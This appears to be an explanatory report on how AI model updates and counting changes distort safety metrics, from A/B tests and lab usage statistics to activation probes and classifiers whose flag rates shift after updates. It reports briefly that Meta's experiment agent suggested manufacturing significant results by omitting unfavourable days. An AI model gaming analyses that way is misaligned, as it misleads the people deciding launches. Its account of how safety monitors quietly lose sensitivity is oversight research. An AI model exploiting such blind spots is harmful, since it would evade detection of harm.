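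A test of Skype's video software shows that an update's effect can be uncertain even when both groups lose equal shares of data. Both groups lost over 10% of their video records, and the time that video spent frozen seemed unchanged, with a difference of −0.03%. Gupchup and colleagues filled in the missing calls by assuming that they resembled the worst tenth of recorded calls, then supposed that the update had made them either 5% better or 5% worse than the recorded data suggested. Freezing fell by 2.47% in the first case and rose by 2.43% in the second. The test had about 30 million observations in each group, so a larger sample would not have helped.

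Sending more data can distort a comparison. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and expected no effect on calls, but the share of attempted calls that connected changed. The new notifications kept the app running for a few extra seconds, which let it upload stored records that it would otherwise have dropped. Figures based on data from Skype's own servers remained valid.

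### Measuring the loss

Gupchup and colleagues describe two ways to measure how much data is missing. The anchor method pairs each record from a user's device with a more reliable record of the same event on the company's server. If the server recorded 1,000 calls and the devices reported 960 of them, the loss rate is 4%. The sequence method needs no server record. The app numbers its events, so if events 1, 2, 4 and 5 arrive, event 3 is missing.

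On more than a billion Skype calls, the anchor and sequence methods gave loss estimates that differed by less than half a percentage point. The anchor method is more accurate, but it works only when the event reaches the server, so it can't measure losses among calls that never connected. The sequence method can be used for ratings, which usually have no matching server record. It underestimates losses in short sequences, since a missing event at the end leaves no gap, and Skype needed at least two weeks of data to apply it widely. It would also miss losses caused by a bug that acted before the app numbered the event.

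Skype treated metrics as invalid if they relied on events with loss rates above 5%. This limit came from simulations in which both groups lost the same share of events, so it doesn't account for unequal losses. AI products may lose less of some kinds of telemetry. Few chatbot messages should go missing, for example, because they normally have to reach the operator's servers before the model can answer them. Records of ratings, dismissed suggestions and an agent's actions on a user's own computer are more likely to be lost.

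### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a test, so it is good at exposing recording faults introduced by a release. But it can't ensure that the people who later produce a given record are similar across groups. Snap tested a notification change that had nothing to do with the app's speed, yet many speed measurements shifted. The notifications had changed how many people opened the app, and the app can only measure opening times for people who open it.

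Xie and colleagues therefore compare the share of users in each group who have any data for a metric. They applied this check to 11 performance metrics in 61 tests, and in more than 20% of the tests, most of the metrics failed. All 61 tests had changed how many days people used Snapchat, so the failure rate is probably lower for tests in general. But the underlying problem would remain even with perfect assignment and no lost data.

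A metric can also mean different things in the two groups even when the data comes from the right people. If a new model doubled a harm's prevalence but halved the detector's sensitivity, the two changes would cancel out, as in the earlier flag-rate example, and the A/B test would show almost no difference. Comparing group sizes and loss rates would not reveal the error, because no conversations would be missing and the detector would have read them all. Finding it would require a labelled audit in both groups.

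Changes in the frequency of rare harms are hard to detect because they require very large samples. Even for common events, a test can be too small. One MSN test recorded a 0.5% rise in page views per user, which would have mattered to the business, but the test could not reliably detect any change below 7.8%. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and an update raises its frequency by a fifth. Even with a perfect detector, a company would need about 4.3 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Most AI companies could not collect that many, though the largest could.

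Short tests can also mislead about long-term effects. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time message suggesting that they add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07% over the four-week test, but the effect was confined to the visit in which the message appeared. Misuse may instead increase later if people need weeks to discover how to get around a new model's safeguards. By then everyone may have the new version, leaving no comparison group unless the company has kept some users on the old one.

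### Experiments on language-model products

The cases so far come from websites and apps studied between 2017 and 2021. Accounts from 2026 suggest that some basic checks have become routine, at least among companies that publish their methods. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found no sample ratio mismatch in any of its reported tests of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It was harder to tell what the signals in those tests described.

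The Copilot team introduced a new model and counted how often users dismissed its suggestions. Dismissals per user rose by 12.24% relative to the previous system with the model alone, but fell by 10.06% when the team also made four changes to how the editor handled suggestions. Both results only just reached significance, and Dmitriev and colleagues describe a stronger one at Bing that disappeared when the company repeated the test with twice the traffic. A more convincing comparison held the model fixed and tested one of the four changes, which stopped suggestions that a user had ignored from reappearing in another form. Dismissals fell by 22.40%, while accepted suggestions did not change significantly. The fall may accurately measure a drop in annoyance, but it would be wrong to read it as an improvement in the model, because both groups used the same one.

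The denominator problem persists with language models, and conversation may make it worse, since a different model can change how much people say. *MATRI* (2026) compared two versions of a maternal-health assistant, one that retrieves documents before answering and one based on recognising the user's intent. The groups had similar numbers of active users, 3,198 and 3,039, but they sent 17,011 and 10,899 substantive messages. If 50 people in each group had received one dangerous answer, the rate would have been 2.9 per thousand messages in the retrieval group and 4.6 in the other. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes A/B tests of every model update, measures depth of engagement only among users who engaged at all, so an update that attracts more casual users could lower the average without reducing anyone's use.

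At Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, a new model shortened sessions by 19%. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, therefore analysed only the first 50 messages of one session from each user, so that long sessions would not dominate the comparison. Language models judged whether users' messages showed behaviours such as distress or insight, and produced usable labels for 98.46% of the control group's exchanges and 98.20% of the treatment group's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missing labels did not bias the comparison. That is slightly too strong, since Gupchup's formula shows that equal losses can still cause interaction bias. But with less than 2% missing, the unlabelled exchanges would have to be very unusual to produce the largest reported gains.

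Zhu and colleagues also give an example of a safety signal improving for a bad reason. In simulated conversations, choosing replies to maximise users' agreement reduced signs of distress by 2.91 percentage points. The simulated users also wrote 2.40 fewer words per message, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in signs of distress to users disclosing less rather than to better welfare. The model they released was optimised for a wider set of behaviours, and signs of distress among its real users did not change significantly.

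A second record of the same outcome can help resolve such ambiguities. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned customer-support assistant at Airbnb. Replies that routed the user to a human after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of turns, and replies that merely offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. On their own, these drops could have suggested that the assistant was keeping people who needed help from reaching a human. But the rate of actual handoffs to humans was 8.56% in the control group and 8.20% in the treatment group. With about 1,300 users in each group, the test could have missed a modest decline and was too small to reveal much about the most serious cases. Most of Airbnb's sensitive safety categories account for well under 0.1% of turns, so the company monitors them separately instead of relying on estimates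 from its replay tests.

Companies can also run only a limited number of live tests, because each one uses traffic and takes days. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluator that predicts the results of engagement tests on an AI assistant before they run. Other researchers propose replacing human participants with language models. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) argue that tests on simulated users are "correct only by assumption", whereas tests on people are correct by design. They add that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users would be most useful. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where companies would most like to simulate the harms they can't ethically or practically test on real users.

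AI systems have begun to help interpret live tests too. Meta built an agent that retrieves and checks experiment results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent took ten minutes to explain a strange metric that would otherwise have taken someone a day. Meta's systems had been counting some events twice on days when the versions under test rotated. But in some sessions, the agent also suggested ways to manufacture a significant result, such as leaving out unfavourable days. Meta now audits completed sessions for this, and Daley and colleagues say that launch decisions should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration chosen before the test begins.

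## Usage telemetry and published figures at AI labs

AI labs normally publish usage figures without a control group. They report one number for all users, whichever version of the product those users had, and outsiders must judge whether a change in that number came from the users, the product or the method of counting.

### From conversations to statistics

Labs have far more conversations than people could read, and reading them would invade users' privacy, so language models do most of the labelling. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system for doing this. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's output, describes the main steps. A model is told to leave out personal details as it reads each conversation and extracts facets, such as a short description of what the user wanted. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters, summarises each cluster,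 and drops those with too few users or conversations (fewer than 50, for example). Another model grades the remaining summaries for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

The minimum cluster size protects users, but it can hide rare harms. Suppose 120 conversations in a sample concern a new type of fraud. Analysts will see them if they form one cluster, but a different labelling model might describe them in more varied terms, so that they form three clusters of 40, all too small to appear. This could happen because Anthropic planned to keep moving Clio to its latest Claude models to improve the privacy safeguards.

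OpenAI Signals, a public dataset on ChatGPT use, uses fixed categories instead of clusters. For its first edition, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages for each month from July 2024 to December 2025. A language model classified each message, for example by whether it was related to work and which of 24 topics it fitted. The logging system that supplied the sample had changed over time, so OpenAI weighted the messages to give each day its true share of the month's traffic. No weight exceeded 1.5, and OpenAI describes the overall effect as minor. The logging change therefore seems to have distorted the data little, although these weights would not correct for a fault that lost one kind of message every day.

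OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can learn much about any single message from them. A message can count toward up to 21 of the breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. Its largest possible effect, calculated as the square root of the summed squares, is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87, and OpenAI bases the amount of noise on that figure. The noise should make little difference to the count for a topic with 10,000 messages, but it could matter for one with 20.

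Sample size matters more for rare harms. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, a sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. A dataset that reliably tracks common uses such as homework and cooking can therefore miss a doubling of a rare harm.

### What the studies exclude, and what changes between editions

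The first edition of Signals covered only consumer accounts with a declared age of at least 18. It reused the labelling prompts from OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which also left out banned accounts, logged-out users and people who opted out of having their messages used for training. Excluding banned accounts matters for safety because a stricter banning policy would remove some past misuse from the sample.

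Reusing the prompts keeps the category definitions fixed, but a new model could still interpret the same prompt differently. The third edition, described in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), extends the data to September 2026. This edition excludes business accounts and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

Anthropic has changed how it describes Claude Code use from one study to the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) focuses on how long the agent works alone and how often people intervene. A later study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It builds on the earlier measures of autonomy but introduces a new framework for describing the sessions. The two studies overlap in time, so Anthropic could apply both sets of labels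 to the same sessions and see how they differ.

### How product changes enter the figures

A new feature can change the labels even if the prompts and the labelling model stay fixed. Under the Signals prompt, the model classifies the user's last message in the context of earlier messages in the same conversation. Suppose ChatGPT gains the ability to remember a user's job from previous conversations. The user no longer needs to mention it, so a request that would have been labelled as work may now be labelled as personal. The measured share of work use would then fall even though the person was still using ChatGPT for the same job.

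Image upload can change how a message is classified even when the request is the same. Signals gives each message one topic and has separate topics for mathematics and image analysis. A student who used to type out an equation can now photograph it, so either topic could apply. If the labelling model assigns image analysis, the message counts towards multimedia instead of technical help.

A new default model can change what people type. If it ends its answers by offering to do more, many users will reply with a quick "yes", and each of those replies is another message to classify. Coding agents reduce the number of messages, since one instruction can start a long stretch of work. When programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, their work no longer appears in Signals at all, so technical help may appear to decline even as people use AI for more of it.

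The users change as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, and that its user base has become more global. This growth is only partly due to the company's own releases, and a monthly share of messages can't show how much. Classifiers may also perform differently as traffic grows in languages that used to be rare.

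### Measuring how long agents work alone

Anthropic's study of autonomy measures the length of Claude Code's turns, from when it starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

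Anthropic noticed that this rise was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, each launch should have produced a jump, so the company suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent, giving it harder tasks and benefiting from product improvements. The inference is sound, but new models could still have had effects that didn't appear as jumps. A more capable model can shorten turns by finishing a given task sooner and lengthen them by encouraging users to attempt longer tasks, and these effects could cancel out in the week of a release. Users may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so its effect would appear gradually. The smooth rise therefore shows that no release caused a large, immediate net change, but not how much the models contributed overall. Anthropic says that it can't measure the causes separately.

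From mid-January the trend partly reversed, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work were partly responsible. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If users produce a million turns a week, the 99.9th percentile is the length exceeded by 1,000 of them. If new users then add another million short turns, it becomes the length exceeded by 2,000 turns, which is shorter. An overseer who tracked this figure as a warning sign of growing autonomy would see an improvement even if every existing user behaved exactly as before.

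Anthropic also compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

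Grouping users by experience is better than reporting a single average, because an influx of beginners can't lower the figure for experienced users. But it doesn't fully separate users' habits from product changes. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and most of those who reached 750 sessions did so later, using a newer version of the product. Many people who disliked the agent would have left before then. Comparing beginners and experienced users within the same week would remove the effect of product changes, but not the effect of people leaving.

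Labs can also study a steadier group of users, such as their own staff. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The rising success rate makes the drop in interventions easier to interpret as an improvement, because fewer interventions alone could equally mean that people had stopped paying attention.

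The automatic-approval figure has since become harder to interpret. When Anthropic collected it, users had to choose to turn approval prompts off, which was a reasonable sign of trust. Auto mode is now the default on several paid plans, so a high share of sessions without manual approval would largely reflect Anthropic's choice of default. Figures from before and after the change therefore can't be compared as a measure of trust.

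Anthropic analyzes other companies' agents one action at a time because it can't reliably link separate requests to its public interface into sessions. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email, and had Claude rate each for risk and autonomy. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that share would roughly halve if a new model made twice as many harmless calls and the same number of irreversible ones.

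Anthropic believes many of the riskiest-looking actions in the sample were tests rather than real use. If customers run more tests when a new model appears, measured risk could rise at each launch even if real use were no riskier. Anthropic validated Claude's ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

### Child-safety reports

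Besides figures on general use, AI labs publish a few on specific harms. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such cases. The number of reports rose steeply in 2025, as image features spread and OpenAI expanded its capacity to review cases. For January to June 2025, OpenAI counted 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces for the same months of 2026, both up 69%.

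User growth could account for most or all of the increase in reports. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If it had about 530 million in the first half of 2025, which is plausible for such a fast-growing product, the number of reports per user did not change. Weekly ChatGPT users are only a rough denominator, however, because the reports cover all of OpenAI's platforms.

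The count also depends on what people can do with the product and how OpenAI looks for abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company reports both uploads and requests. Some users upload abuse material and ask ChatGPT to describe it, which was impossible before the product accepted images. OpenAI finds known files by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a library of fingerprints. It uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find material that may be new, and human experts review cases that a classifier flags. A larger library, a more sensitive classifier or more reviewers would each raise the count even if abuse did not increase.

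Limited review capacity can also keep the count of confirmed cases down. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team responsible for reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up with disturbing content. When flagged messages wait in a queue, the number of confirmed cases depends partly on how many reviewers are available.

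OpenAI's counting rules make a rise in confirmed cases less reliable as evidence of even a minimum amount of harm. The company may send several reports about one user or file, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Its content count can also include the same file more than once. The totals therefore show that OpenAI finds and reports this material on a large scale, but not whether abuse of its products is growing. Publishing hash matches separately would help, because a model update doesn't change a file's fingerprint. OpenAI would also have to state when it changed the hash library or the matching threshold.

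A new scanning process at one company can make report counts misleading. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and newspapers and politicians described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. The public misread the increase for about six months, until Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames both the form, which had a single ambiguous checkbox, and Amazon, which supplied almost no detail. Amazon had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced many false positives.

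NCMEC now breaks down its count of AI-related reports, which *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts at more than 1.5 million for 2025. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. Just over 7,000 involved users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. Another 30,000 or so concerned attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 concerned people using AI tools to alter existing abuse files. The problem is serious, but the total is a poor measure of its size.

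A change in the law can have the same effect. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the REPORT Act, which widened what companies must report. NCMEC thinks the new figure is closer to the truth, but the change in the law means it can't be compared with figures from earlier years.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI explained its October 2025 estimates much better. Besides the figures for psychosis and emotional attachment, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two rates differ in what they count as well as in their denominators. Users can also appear in more than one category, so adding the categories would count some people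 twice.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. For example, if false alarms made up 0.03 percentage points of the 0.07% figure for psychosis or mania, a better detector that cut them to 0.01 would lower the figure to 0.05%, a drop of more than a quarter, even though users had not changed.

OpenAI also estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's answers. The table compares the three kinds of evidence it used. The automated results show the reduction in failures, calculated here from the compliance scores in OpenAI's tests.

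| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in failures on automated tests | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |
| Compared with | earlier GPT-5 | earlier GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

The agreement among all nine figures is good evidence that the answers improved. The figures don't give a single size for the improvement, because the tests used deliberately hard conversations and the clinicians compared the update with an older model. The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had made other changes as well, such as rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and expanding access to crisis hotlines, so the improvement in real traffic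 may not be due entirely to the new model.

These figures and earlier ones describe different sets of conversations, so they can all be accurate but should not be multiplied together. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. Combining that with the later 65% reduction would leave 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%, of GPT-4o's poor replies, a total fall of 74%. But when the clinicians compared the updated model directly with GPT-4o, they found a fall of 39% for the same broad type of conversation.

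The shares of users are even harder to read as a trend because OpenAI has not published comparable estimates since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, mentions new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new figure for how many users show signs of distress. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. It measures how well models handle chosen conversations, so it can't be used to update estimates of how often those conversations happen.

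The number of weekly users has passed one billion. Even if the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, the number of people affected would have grown from about 1.35 million at 900 million users to 1.5 million, so more people would need help.

### What outsiders can infer

Practitioners recognise these problems, as the NIST study of post-deployment monitoring shows. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and expanded the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. Participants worried about whether operators could properly monitor new features in an existing product, and whether those features would comply with policy before launch. They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, how large a deviation from it should trigger a review, and how to keep technical and policy documents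 up to date.

One participant asked how monitoring of drift changes when operators react faster to what they see. If a company adjusts its product every time flags rise above a limit, the flag count will look stable, and the evidence of change will be in the list of adjustments, which outsiders rarely see. Participants also complained about unequal access to information and noted that much of what an overseer would need is proprietary.

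The study records expert concerns, based on notes of what people said. It does not estimate how often updates break a signal or how large the errors are. Its workshops took place before most of the releases discussed here, so it probably understates the difficulties with agents.

Laws on frontier AI give overseers more documents, but they do little to make companies disclose changes in how they produce their published figures. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 centre on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so a company that had written a monitoring measure into its framework might have to disclose replacing it. But the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, and a new classifier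 behind a child-safety count or a mental-health estimate would not normally be a material change to one.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to gathering evidence about their most capable models after release and to updating the risk reports they give to the EU's AI Office. A regulator could use those reports to ask about a changed measure. The public might not learn of the change, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

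From published figures alone, an outsider can learn that a harm exists and roughly how common it was at one time. To compare two editions, they would also need the counting rules, exclusions, denominator and labelling model version for each. Labs can publish much of this. For the first edition of Signals, OpenAI released its full labelling prompts, explained whom it had excluded and described how it had corrected for changes in logging. On its child-safety page for 2026, however, it gives two totals and doesn't explain why they rose.

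## Classifier flags after a model update

When a company updates its chatbot, the number of flags can change even if the company leaves its detectors unchanged. The size of the change depends largely on the detector's input, which may be the user's messages, the model's replies, or the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

### What has to stay the same

A prompt detector classifies what the user sends. If its weights, instructions and threshold don't change, it gives a prompt the same score whichever model answers. An update to the chatbot can therefore change the flag rate only by changing what people send. The detector doesn't measure how the chatbot responds, so the number of flagged prompts could stay level even if an update made the chatbot refuse every request for help with violence.

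An output detector classifies the reply, so it works only if the new model's harmful replies resemble the old model's closely enough. Fiedler's AI judge, for example, was far more reliable on one model's answers than on another's. A reply can also look innocent without the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response to this problem, an exchange classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt. Paid testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in it as in separate prompt and output classifiers used together.

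Text-based detectors are easier to reuse across chatbots, but many are themselves language models that companies also update. Google DeepMind gave three Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 25.5% of short, harmless questions about security, Flash 14.1% and Pro 6.7%. Pro missed 16.0% of short attack prompts, while Flash missed 8.6%. These models differ in size rather than release date, but the result shows that replacing the model behind a text detector changes both s and f, even if the instructions stay the same.

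An activation probe depends most heavily on the chatbot. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of several thousand numbers that encode what the model has computed so far. A probe learns which patterns in these numbers go with harmful text. It needs very little extra computation because the chatbot has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe keeps working after an update only if the new model encodes harm in nearly the same way as the old one.

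### How a fixed probe misreads a new model

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far x lies along it. If x moves at right angles to w, the score doesn't change.

Suppose harmless and harmful prompts form two round clouds of points of the same size, and the harmful cloud's centre is two standard deviations further along w. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. An update then rotates the harmful cloud 30 degrees around the harmless one. The clouds are as far apart as before, so the new model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt equally well. But the distance between them along w falls to 2 × cos 30°, or about 1.73 standard deviations,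 because the rest of the separation is now at right angles to w and doesn't affect the score.

An update can also shift the scores of harmful and harmless cases in the same direction. The table compares these changes, assuming that 0.2% of cases are harmful and no records are lost. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

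| Change in the activations | AUC | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% | 1.07% |
| Harmful cloud rotates by 30° | 0.89 | 1.0% | 28% | 1.05% |
| Harmful cloud rotates by 60° | 0.76 | 1.0% | 9% | 1.02% |
| Both clouds move one standard deviation towards "harmful" | 0.92 | 9.2% | 75% | 9.4% |
| Both clouds move one standard deviation towards "harmless" | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.06% |

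A 60-degree rotation reduces the probe's sensitivity by three quarters but hardly changes the flag rate, because most of the flags were already false alarms. Shifting both clouds of activations together leaves the AUC unchanged but sharply raises or lowers the flag rate, even though users are sending the same prompts.

Real updates rotate activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

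Based on the simple geometry, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in AUC, so the angle alone is a poor warning sign. Some updates hardly move the activations. In a preliminary check, models trained further by reinforcement learning alone were too close to their base models to serve as a test.

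The probes' flags changed more than their AUC. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes' false positive rates were 29% to 42% for the base models and 38% to 68% for the reasoning models.

These probes could be reused because each successor was derived from the model they were trained on. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes performed no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two separately trained models whose activations have the same size. A company that trains its next model from scratch should therefore expect to need new probes, even if the old ones kept working well after smaller updates.

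### Duan's test of twelve updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of routine updates. Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the old probes to the updated models' activations.

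Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Three of these kept the added weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one, QLoRA, fine-tuned an already quantized model.

With six layers and five versions of each probe, the design gave 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three kinds of quantized model were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

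| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization, which operators use to compress a model and save money, did little damage, but fine-tuning often did a lot. Merging the added weights made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the change in weights rather than the way the software applied them.

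When Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The activations still contained most of the information needed to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but the old probes were measuring the wrong direction.

Damage also depended on what a probe was looking for.

| Target of the probe | Large drops | Median change in AUC | Median change in sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
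|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

These averages include quantization, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantized models made up a third of the cells for each target but had only 16 large drops in total, so at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for personal information had a large drop. This may be partly because one of the three LoRA datasets trained the models to remove personal information. However, safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always disable the probe for it.

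The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests, because all 2,520 come from 21 updated models. The merged models repeat the separate LoRA ones, so the main fine-tuning results come from eight training runs. Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with different random seeds and got similar damage. The models are small, the high-stakes prompts came from templates, and a company's own release may involve far more training than a LoRA update. Most of the tests applied probes to the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt, so probes that monitor responses may be more fragile than the main results suggest.

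### Why AUC can miss the damage

A fall of 0.024 in AUC can mean a much larger loss of sensitivity at the one threshold an operator uses, because AUC averages over every possible threshold. The operator's threshold has to be strict because nearly all traffic is harmless. Duan's harmfulness probes had a median AUC of 0.946 before the updates. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC means a sensitivity of 48% at a 1% false positive rate. Lowering the AUC by 0.024 reduces the sensitivity to 37%, so the probe catches about a fifth fewer harmful prompts. The predicted loss of about 10 percentage points matches the median loss that Duan measured.

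AUC doesn't always fall less than sensitivity. The personal-information probes lost more AUC, perhaps because they caught few cases to begin with at the strict threshold used to measure sensitivity. The sensitivity figures are also rough, because each test set held at most about 150 harmless prompts and a 1% false positive rate amounts to one or two of them.

Duan's figures give the sensitivity at the threshold that produces 1% false positives after the update, but in practice the old threshold stays in place until someone changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of keeping the old threshold. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they also tested on a second set of prompts,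 making 18 comparisons.

No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for a failure. Yet false positive rates at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by more than half in another. In the most extreme case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with a chat model raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's sensitivity also rose, from 40% to 79%, so it missed less harm. If the scores followed a bell curve of constant width, shifting them all by 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this rise in false positives.

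Updating Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The probe's sensitivity fell from 74% to 37% and its false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it was, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the flag rate would fall from about 1.1% to 0.13%. An operator could easily mistake this for a ninefold improvement in safety, even though the prompts were the same.

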